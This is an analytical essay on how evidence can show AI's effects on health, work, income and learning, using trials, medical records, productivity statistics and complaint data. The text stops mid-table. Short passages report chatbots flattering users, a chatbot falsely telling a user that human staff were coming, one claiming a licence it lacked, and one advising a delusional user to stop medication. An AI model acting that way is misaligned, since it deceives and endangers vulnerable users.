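The best evidence about a serious illness comes from Swedish breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray image, or to screening in which AI software analyzed each image, assigned it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

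Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily make women healthier, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which are missed at screening and found before the next round or within two years. If AI catches dangerous tumours earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 106,000 women and reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% reduction as a finding.

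The trial does support the more modest claim that AI screening was no worse and reduced radiologists' workload. The researchers had decided beforehand to count it as no worse if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%, and they narrowly did.

Another result looks stronger than it is. *Sensitivity*, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and this difference was statistically significant. The published rates imply roughly these numbers:

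| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 262 | 93 | 262 / 355 = 73.8% |
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 338 / 420 = 80.5% |

AI screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 / 431 = 78.4%. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from cancers that would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and others might never have needed treatment.

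The AI group also had fewer of the larger interval tumours (38 compared with 48), which would be good news if a bigger trial found the same. Even interval cancers are a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that matters most to patients, here deaths from breast cancer.

### Searching psychiatric records for harm

Trials of a few thousand people will usually miss harms that affect one person in 10,000. Medical records cover many more people, and two research groups have searched them for signs that chatbots made patients' mental illness worse.

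According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a team there screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark. The researchers searched more than 10 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them read these notes and judged that 38 patients might have been harmed. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions, while 6 had suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 had eating disorders. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

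Reiter considers such data probably the best way to get a representative picture of harm, and points out that the cases make up less than 0.1% of patients. But staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so this percentage isn't a rate of harm. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. Use was lower for much of the Danish period, but even if only 10% of patients had used one, that would be about 5,400 people, and staff recorded chatbot use for 126.

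The 38 cases among 126 users (30%) don't give a meaningful rate of harm, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's delusion than that it suggested a recipe. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right that there are many more, but helpful uses are probably underrecorded too. He also thinks that greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes over time.

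Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026 and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Of these 73 patients, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, and 28 had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use.

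The researchers put the prevalence of "AI psychosis" at 0.013%, or 28 of 215,712 patients. They describe the 215,712 in one place as everyone receiving mental health care and in another as people with a psychosis diagnosis. If they were everyone receiving care and one in 20 had psychosis, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of the patients with psychosis, 20 times the published figure. Either way, the count includes only cases that a clinician recorded.

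Bergson and colleagues also say that their estimate converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The two estimates can't confirm each other, because the first covers patients whom a chatbot apparently made worse over more than three years, while OpenAI's covers users who show symptoms in one week, whatever the cause.

Cause is just as hard to establish. Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among those who had used AI harmlessly. Chatbots might be especially risky when psychosis is starting. But people who are becoming psychotic may also spend whole nights talking to a chatbot because they are already ill, and doctors probably ask more about recent behaviour when a patient first falls ill. The researchers judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously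 healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

They also note that 24 of the 28 interactions were recorded after GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, was released in May 2024. However, that period makes up more than half of the study, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were growing.

Some clinicians have seen little of this. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) quotes John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston who expected a wave of such patients after reading the news but never saw one. His experience is compatible with the Vanderbilt data, since 28 cases in 40 months is about one every six weeks across a whole medical centre.

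Hospitals could come much closer to measuring a rate by asking every psychiatric patient about AI use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. To test whether AI use contributes to psychosis, researchers could compare the earlier AI use of newly psychotic patients with that of similar people who stayed well. They would need chat records from before the illness began, because AI use during the illness may be a symptom of it.

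### What people tell ChatGPT about suicide

AI companies see distress that never reaches a clinic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

That number is alarming, but suicidal thinking is common in any large population. In American surveys from 2015 to 2019, about 1.3% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. To compare this yearly figure with a weekly one, we need to know how long each person was in danger. If it was one week, about 1.3% / 52 = 0.025% of adults would be in danger in a typical week. If it was six weeks, about 0.15% would be.

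OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% isn't obviously high, because it is about what we might see if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. The comparison is rough, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world, many would never mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, and a sign of possible intent is not the same as a plan.

False alarms add to the uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are really planning suicide and OpenAI's system detects 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.07% of the other 999,000, that adds about 700 people. The total would be about 1,500, or 0.15% of users, and nearly half would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that it must accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that small changes in method can greatly change the estimates.

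OpenAI can use the estimate to gauge how many people might need a good response, but the figure would be the same whether ChatGPT talked all of them out of suicide or made all of them worse. It could even rise because ChatGPT had improved, if people came to trust it with thoughts they had told nobody.

OpenAI also reports that an updated model gave undesired responses in suicide and self-harm conversations about 65% less often. This is probably a good sign, but it measures the model's behaviour and doesn't show what users did afterwards. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with these, so a change in the 0.15% figure might reflect a new counting method.

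### Why national suicide figures would miss an effect

Deaths are the most serious outcome, and governments already count them. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025.

Suppose AI changed the number by 1%, or about 490 deaths a year. Even if nothing else changed, the total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about

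√48,800 ≈ 221 deaths.

The effect would therefore be about 2.2 times the chance variation in a single year, which would be just detectable if we knew exactly how many suicides to expect without AI. If we instead estimate that number from the previous year's total, which also varies by chance, the standard deviation of the difference rises to √2 × 221 ≈ 312. The effect is then only 1.6 times the chance variation, too small to distinguish from chance by the usual standard.

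Ordinary swings are larger still. The American suicide rate rose by 10% in the two years to 2022, according to CNN's *Suicide deaths reached a record high in the US in 2022* (2023). In 2024 there were about 500 fewer suicides than the year before, almost exactly the 1% in our example, and experts told Newsday that it was hard to know why. The small change in 2025 is no easier to interpret, because AI could have caused several hundred deaths while something else prevented as many.

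National totals also dilute an effect on users, as wellbeing averages do. If 56% of the people at risk used AI, users' risk would have to change by 1% / 0.56 ≈ 1.8% to move the total by 1%. A national rise of 5%, which might stand out from the usual swings, would require a rise of about 9% among users. Families' lawsuits over individual deaths could therefore be entirely justified even if the national figures showed no effect.

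Broader surveys have the same weakness. SAMHSA (2026), the American agency for mental health and substance use, reports that most behavioural health indicators for people aged 12 to 25 were stable or falling over the five years to 2025. Chatbots spread rapidly in those years, so this is some evidence that they did not cause very large harm. But young people may also have been recovering from the pandemic, which could hide a smaller harm.

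### Linking chatbot use to health records

National totals don't record who used AI, and AI companies don't know what happened to their users. If users agreed, a university or health authority could match their AI usage data to their medical records without giving the company those records. This would provide the number of people exposed, the denominator that the Danish and Vanderbilt searches lacked. It would also show whether heavy use began before or after someone fell ill.

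Linking records wouldn't by itself remove confounding, so the evidence would be much stronger if companies also randomized which users get a change. Withholding a promising safeguard from suicidal users for a year would be hard to defend. But when a company is releasing a safeguard gradually anyway, it could choose at random who gets it first, and researchers could compare the groups' health records for the weeks before the rest get it.

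Even then, deaths would be too rare to reveal anything but large effects. Suppose two groups of a million Americans use different versions of a chatbot for a year. At the national rate of 13.7 suicides per 100,000 people, each group would have about 137 suicides. The groups would have to differ by about 46 deaths, or a third, for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Suicide attempts are far more common than suicide deaths. CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* cites an estimate that 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over attempted suicide in 2024, about 1% of that age group and 59 times the number of deaths. If a quarter of attempts led to a hospital visit, each group of a million people would have about 2,500 visits in a year, and a difference of about 8% between groups could be detected. A release staggered over only a few weeks would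 require many more users, but ChatGPT has enough.

Only about half of the participants in Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment shared their ChatGPT records, and people with suicidal thoughts may be even less willing to share theirs. The results of a study that needs such records would then apply mainly to people who trust researchers with their conversations.

Linked records could also uncover benefits that nobody would think to report. If a chatbot tells a million people to see a doctor about a racing heart, records could show how many went, how many had a heart rhythm disorder, and how many of those later had a stroke.

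## Do figures on work, income and learning show people gaining?

Economists in Denmark have linked chatbot use to pay and working hours, while health researchers have barely begun to link it to medical records. Governments also publish national figures on output, wages and exam results. Tracing a single hour that AI saves helps show what we can learn from these figures.

Suppose a bookkeeper completes 40 sets of accounts in a 40-hour week, and AI lets her do the same work in 39 hours.

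| What happens next | Who gains | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| She completes another set of accounts, and her pay stays the same | Her employer | Output, profits |
| She completes another set and gets a raise | She does | Output, earnings |
| Her employer charges clients less | The clients | Price indices |
| She goes home an hour early on the same pay | She does | Hours worked, hourly pay |
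| She takes longer breaks | She does | Time-use diaries |
| Her firm employs 40 bookkeepers and lays one off | Her employer | Employment, profits |

*Labour productivity* is output divided by hours worked. It rises by about 2.5% whether the bookkeeper gets a raise, she goes home early or a colleague loses his job, so a rise doesn't show who gained. It doesn't rise at all if she takes longer breaks, although she is better off. If AI saves her an hour on her own tax return, none of the usual economic statistics will include that hour.

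### How fast did American productivity grow?

In February 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the survey of what users would want for giving up AI, estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025. That was nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* quotes his conclusion that the country is moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", and notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

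Brynjolfsson published his estimate before the official figure came out. He relied partly on reported economic growth of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, but The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives the official estimate as 1.4%, held down by a government shutdown. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth at 2.2% for 2025 as a whole compared with 2024, and at 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. Both measures are legitimate, but 2.2% is no higher than the average since 1947 and is down from 3.0% in 2024.

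The latest productivity figures look stronger. In December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 4.9% for the third quarter, the fastest in six years. This is an annualised rate, so productivity rose by about 1.2% in those three months. It rose by 2.4% over the year to that quarter.

Such figures can change a lot after publication. A month earlier, the first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. In March, statisticians also lowered their count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left their output figures unchanged, which raised productivity growth for both years. The new count is probably more accurate, but some of the apparent acceleration came from this revision.

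### Did AI cause the growth?

One rival explanation is investment. Workers with more equipment usually produce more per hour, but somebody has to pay for the equipment. *Total factor productivity* allows for this by measuring output relative to labour and capital together. In a simple version,

*growth in labour productivity = growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour.*

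If capital receives 35% of income and capital per hour grows by 4%, labour productivity rises by 1.4% even if nobody finds a better way to work. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimated the chance that the United States had entered a period of fast growth by the end of 2025. The estimate was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on total factor productivity.

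Spending on data centres also adds directly to GDP, though perhaps by less than people assume. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. But much of the equipment is imported, and imports don't add to GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate an economy without the building boom, and found that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He also sees early signs that using AI has raised productivity, but calls them small and debatable.

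Average productivity also depends on the mix of workers. If nine workers each produce $60 an hour and a tenth produces $20, the average is $56. If the tenth leaves, the average rises 7% to $60, although nobody has become more productive. The Economist argues that stricter immigration policy and a fall in temporary employment had this kind of effect in 2025. Workers have also stayed in their jobs longer and become better at them, according to an economist quoted in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026).

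The Economist also estimates AI's contribution from the bottom up. Generative AI assisted with 4.1% of American working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. If it makes those hours 15% to 30% more productive, it adds

1.6 × 0.15 ≈ 0.25 to 1.6 × 0.30 ≈ 0.5 percentage points

to productivity growth. The Economist considers even this too generous because it assumes that workers put all the saved time to good use. However, the estimate predates most of the spread of AI agents, which can complete long tasks by themselves.

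Comparisons between industries offer some evidence that AI raises productivity. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher. But fast-growing industries may adopt AI sooner, and adoption explained almost none of the differences in how much each industry added to the national acceleration in productivity. A small group of industries produced most of that acceleration. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists found no meaningful link across the whole economy, but did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

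Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve and concluded that the recent acceleration probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. That seems the best reading of the data up to mid-2026. AI could still have had an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, which would be worth a lot of money but is too small to detect in the national figures.

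Employees received a modest part of the growth, whatever caused it. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.4%, while hourly compensation rose by 0.7% after inflation. Consumer price inflation explains part of this gap, because hourly compensation rose by 4.2% before adjusting for it. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, and profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%. These figures show that productivity can grow much faster than pay, but they don't show that AI moved money from workers to owners.

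### The J-curve, and what would count against it

Brynjolfsson has a reason to expect large gains even if they have been slow to appear. Firms that adopt a major technology first have to train people and reorganise work, so their measured productivity can dip before it climbs, forming a J on a graph. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its procedures around AI. Sales fall by 5% while hours stay the same. Measured productivity falls because statisticians count the hours but not the new procedures. If the procedures later raise sales by 10%, measured productivity jumps, partly because of work the firm did years earlier.

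Past technologies offer some evidence that productivity gains can take years to appear. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, productivity growth was slow for 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, then doubled for a decade from 1915. Growth followed a similar pattern with computers, speeding up from 1995 to 2005. Imas writes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that tasks AI doesn't help with can become bottlenecks. If the bookkeeper finishes her accounts early but a partner still takes a week to sign them, clients may not get them any sooner.

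Gains may also be hard to find because GDP doesn't separately count intermediate inputs, such as AI that a firm buys to help produce something else. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, therefore constructed their own measure of American AI output, which grew by more than 2,000% a year after they adjusted for quality. But they judge quality largely by benchmark performance, and they acknowledge that its relationship to economic value is uncertain. Their measure also doesn't show how much people benefit from the AI produced.

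The J-curve argument is plausible, but it can explain both low productivity, because firms are still investing, and high productivity, because those investments have started to pay off. To test it, we need to state its predictions in advance. Total factor productivity should start to catch up with labour productivity, and gains should spread beyond a few industries. Firms that have finished reorganising should also produce more per hour than similar firms that haven't started. If they still don't after several years, that would be strong evidence that the gains are smaller than Brynjolfsson expects.

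*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes Erik Brynjolfsson's bet with the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. It has averaged 2.3% since the end of 2019, so Brynjolfsson will probably win if growth is above roughly 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. But the bet is a poor test of AI's effect, because much of the growth so far came before most firms used generative AI.

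### Danish pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, use data on individual workers. With Denmark's statistics office, they ran surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, each time inviting 115,000 people and receiving about 25,000 responses. The surveys covered 11 occupations, including accountants, programmers, journalists and teachers, that were among those where chatbots seemed most useful. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

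Using chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings once the researchers accounted for the fact that users already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After two years, they could rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. Without that adjustment, users earned 9% more than similar non-users where employers encouraged chatbots and 4% more where they didn't. Hours didn't change, and even people who used chatbots every day, or reported saving more than an hour a day, had no detectable rise in pay.

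Whether it is surprising that the study detected no rise in pay depends on how much time people saved. An earlier version of the paper put the average at about 3% of working time, or just over an hour in a 37-hour Danish week. The study would have detected a pay rise if employers had passed on the full 3%, but it might well have missed one if they had passed on only a third of that.

Most users (85%) said they spent some of the time they saved on other work tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. AI also created new tasks for around 8% of users where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, and for about 17% where employers promoted them. Roughly a third of these new tasks involved checking AI's output or complying with rules. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, largely from dealing with students' use of it. The time savings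 that users report can therefore leave out work that AI creates for their colleagues.

Users who changed occupation did much better, with earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter better-paid jobs by giving them expertise they lack. That may be true, but people often change jobs because the new one pays more, and newcomers may turn to chatbots because they have more to learn. Comparing these users with job changers who didn't use AI would be more informative.

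The study's main weakness is that it could miss spillovers. If AI lowered pay across a whole occupation, users and non-users could still have similar pay. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations together kept a steady 20% share of the country's earnings and hours. The records also end in December 2024, so they provide little evidence about the effects of today's more capable AI.

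### Young workers in exposed jobs

American payroll records suggest that some people have lost out. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied data from ADP, which processes wages for millions of workers. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, they found that after ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 16% relative to trend, while employment of senior workers held steady. A British study also found that firms exposed to AI cut junior jobs in particular.

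AI may have reduced jobs for beginners because it is good at many of the tasks firms give them. But technology companies also cut back after hiring unusually many people during the pandemic, and beginners are often the first to suffer when firms stop hiring.

Danish data provide a more direct test. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it did not come from firms that had adopted chatbots. Firms that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed young workers at about the same rates as firms that didn't. This counts heavily against the idea that AI is already doing young workers' jobs. AI could still have an effect, because a firm may stop hiring in anticipation of AI before adopting it, or lose customers who now use a chatbot instead.

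Other evidence is mixed. Carollo and colleagues think AI is having some effect on workers early in their careers. By contrast, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, which uses American industry data, associates AI with a shift towards younger workers. Its estimates of AI's effects are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

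Even a correct count of jobs in an occupation wouldn't show how people are doing. If 16 out of 100 young programmers are missing from the payroll, they may be unemployed, studying for another degree or earning more as sales engineers. To find out, researchers would need to follow graduates from before they enter the labour market, which Denmark's records would allow.

### Free time at home

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, provide the best evidence on time saved on personal tasks such as tax returns. They tracked which websites more than 200,000 American households visited on their home computers from 2021 to 2024. They concluded that adopting ChatGPT greatly increased leisure browsing but did not change the time spent on productive activities, such as education and job searches. Using a model of how people allocate their time, they infer that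 ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

Comparing adopters with other households directly could be confounded, so the researchers measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021 was on sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. Households with more of this browsing were more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and the researchers attribute the later change in these households' leisure to that extra adoption.

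The trouble is that the extra adoption was small. Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The estimated effect of adoption on leisure browsing is 150 log points, which means about 4.5 times as much. Working backwards, that comes from a difference between households of roughly

0.025 × 1.5 ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

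Any unrelated cause that raised leisure browsing by 4% in the more exposed households could therefore produce the whole result. For example, a student who spent 2021 on homework sites may have graduated by 2024 and had more free time. Blank and colleagues adjusted for age, income, region and broad browsing habits, which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

It is also unclear where the extra leisure time came from, since productive browsing didn't fall. It could have come from offline chores or phone use, which the data don't cover. The direction of the finding is believable, but I would not rely on its size. A full-day time-use diary could show whether people who use AI at home have more free time, and whether they spend it on something they value.

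### Practising with AI, sitting the exam without it

A student who uses AI to hand in better homework may have learned more, or may have skipped the effort that would have taught her something. Researchers can find out which by testing students without access to AI.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) reports an experiment that Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues ran with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, a tutoring version of it, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version had teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. After each practice session, all the students sat an exam without help.

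| | Score in practice, compared with books and notes | Score in the exam, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Practice scores alone would have made both chatbots look like a great success. Students' own judgement was also unreliable, because those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Many had just asked it for the answer. The ordinary chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so the tutoring version may have done better partly because it had the correct solutions. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students can copy their answers just as easily.

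AI may also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total, on tasks that included fractions and reading comprehension. People with AI did better while they had it. When the researchers took it away after about ten minutes, these people solved fewer problems than the control group and gave up more often.

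People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so the trials are better evidence about effort than about lost ability. Some participants may have been annoyed at losing a tool halfway through, or may have seen little reason to work hard in an online study. The trials can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over a school year, which matters much more for education.

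### Tutoring that raised test scores

Other trials have found gains on tests taken without AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared lessons from an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard. Each of the 194 students had one lesson of each kind, on different topics. They learned more than twice as much from the AI tutor, and in less time. The researchers had written the tutor's step-by-step instructions and given it worked solutions. However, the students took the test straight after the lesson, and Harvard physics students are not typical of students in general.

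In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues randomly offered secondary school students a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who weren't offered it. That is a large effect for six weeks, but the control group received no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours with a teacher. A comparison group with the same hours but no AI would have shown how much.

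AI can also help the teacher instead of the student. In *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), some of 900 human tutors, chosen at random, got an AI tool that suggested what to say next. Their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points if the tutor had been among the less effective. The students never used the AI, so they couldn't copy from it.

In all three successful trials, students still had to do the thinking, and teachers or researchers had designed how the AI would be used. In the Turkish trial, the chatbot that would give students the answer did harm. The tutoring version gave hints, but its students did no better in the exam than students with books, so good design may prevent harm without producing a gain. The results also depend on what the control group does, as they did in the wellbeing trials. None of these trials followed students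 for a year, which is roughly how long a school would need to know whether the gains last.

### Finding growths without the software

Experienced professionals could also lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. It measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

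The study covered examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The doctors may have grown used to the software pointing things out. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the doctors also got busier, with total examinations rising from 795 to 1,382. They found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, below their earlier rate without it. Loss of skill would explain that only if the software made up for just part of the loss. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients could explain both falls.

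Productivity figures would not show a loss of skill for as long as the AI keeps working. If a bookkeeper saves an hour a week for five years but can no longer spot errors herself, her output per hour will look excellent until the AI makes a mistake she would once have caught.

### Which series to watch, and how soon they would move

| Series | How soon an effect could appear | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
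| Employment of recent graduates, by occupation | Within months of a change in hiring | Hiring also follows the business cycle |
| Professionals' results on tasks without AI | Within months | Few employers measure them |
| Earnings of AI users, from official records | One to two years, since many people negotiate pay annually | Users differ from non-users |
| Workers' share of output, and pay after inflation | Several years | Many causes besides AI |
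| Time-use diaries | One to two years | Few of them ask about AI |
| Supervised exams without AI | One year, and longer for effects that build up | Exams and students change |
| National productivity | A decade or more for a modest effect | Large swings from year to year |

National productivity comes last even though the government publishes it every quarter. Suppose annual growth typically varies by 1 percentage point around its average for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI adds 0.5 points. The average over *n* years has a standard error of 1/√*n* points. For the effect to be twice that, we would need

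*n* = (2 × 1 / 0.5)² = 16 years.

This assumes we know how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which nobody does. On the same assumptions, an effect of 2 points would stand out after one year, so the series is more useful for ruling out a sudden boom than for measuring a moderate gain.

Supervised exams are more useful if schools also keep homework marks. If AI mainly does the homework for students, homework marks should rise within a year while exam results stay flat or fall. If it teaches them, exam results should rise too. Schools that introduce an AI tutor in some classes a year before others could make the same comparison between classes, with much less risk of mistaking an easier exam for better teaching.

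## What can complaints and incident reports show?

A complaint can reach a regulator on the day something goes wrong, while national productivity and exam results could take a year or much longer to show an effect of AI. Complaints also take little effort to collect, because the people affected report the problems themselves. But those who report may be few and unusual.

### How a case gets on record

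| Record | How a case gets in | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Someone fills in a form or telephones | People who don't blame the chatbot, or don't know they can complain |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone submits a report, usually a news story, and editors review it | Harm that nobody has written about |
| OECD incident monitor | Software gathers news stories and an AI labels them | The same, and details that the AI gets wrong |
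| Lawsuits | Someone finds a lawyer who will take the case | Small harms, and harms that are hard to prove |
| Companies' support records | A user contacts the company | People who give up first; outsiders can't see the rest |

The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in about a year up to mid-2025, according to Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time. Some people complained that they couldn't cancel a subscription or had fallen for a fake ChatGPT site. One said that following bad feeding instructions had made a puppy sick. Others described mental health crises. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having delusions, not to take his medication.

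The FTC removed personal details, so Gizmodo couldn't verify the complaints, and some are hard to interpret. One person accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint". That person may well have been ill, but the complaint can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the illness. Another cited as evidence ChatGPT's statement that it was programmed to deceive users, but a chatbot can produce such a statement whether or not it is true.

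The number of complaints is also a poor measure of the number of people harmed. Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, compared complaints with lists of known victims in four law enforcement cases and found that victims outnumbered complaints by several orders of magnitude in all four (*What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?*, 2016). If one harmed user in 1,000 complains, 93 complaints represent 93,000 people, but if only one in 100,000 does, they represent 9.3 million.

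The people who complained were also unrepresentative of victims. Complaint rates were much lower in heavily Black and heavily Hispanic areas, and much higher in areas with many college graduates. Still, complaint rates were 13% to 17% higher in areas where the share of victims was one standard deviation higher.

Some complaints come from organisations instead of users. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) filed one about "therapist" chatbots on platforms run by Meta and Character.AI. 404 Media reports that the federation's staff had built a chatbot on Meta's platform and instructed it not to claim a licence, but it still told them it was licensed in North Carolina. The complaint is useful evidence about the chatbot's behaviour, but in a count of complaints it would look the same as one from an injured user.

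Incident databases have a similar counting problem. In the database of the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* treats news of the Danish search of psychiatric records as one incident. The AI-written entry describes a study of 54,000 patients but mentions neither the 38 patients whom chatbots might have harmed nor the 32 who had used them constructively. It justifies the incident label by stating that chatbot use "directly led" to worse health, a stronger claim than the researchers made.

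Lawsuits can produce better evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over documents and chat logs. But suing is expensive, so few people will do it over a minor harm, such as a bad week or a wrong answer about tax. The number of lawsuits also doesn't show how many people were harmed, because one suit can cover several people, as when two families sued Character.AI in December 2024. Until a court has tested the claims, they are one side's account, and many cases settle before that happens.

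A company's own support records could be the most informative, since the company can see the conversation behind each complaint and knows how many people use the product. But some complaints never reach the company. The mother in Utah had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. A user in Pennsylvania told the FTC about repeated ChatGPT messages saying that human support staff were on their way to help, followed by one saying it had never contacted anyone. Someone who believes the earlier messages has no reason to complain elsewhere. Regulators can demand internal records that researchers can't get. In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

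### When complaints double and the risk halves

Suppose a chatbot has a million users in its first year and four million in its second, while improvements to the model halve the rate of harm:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
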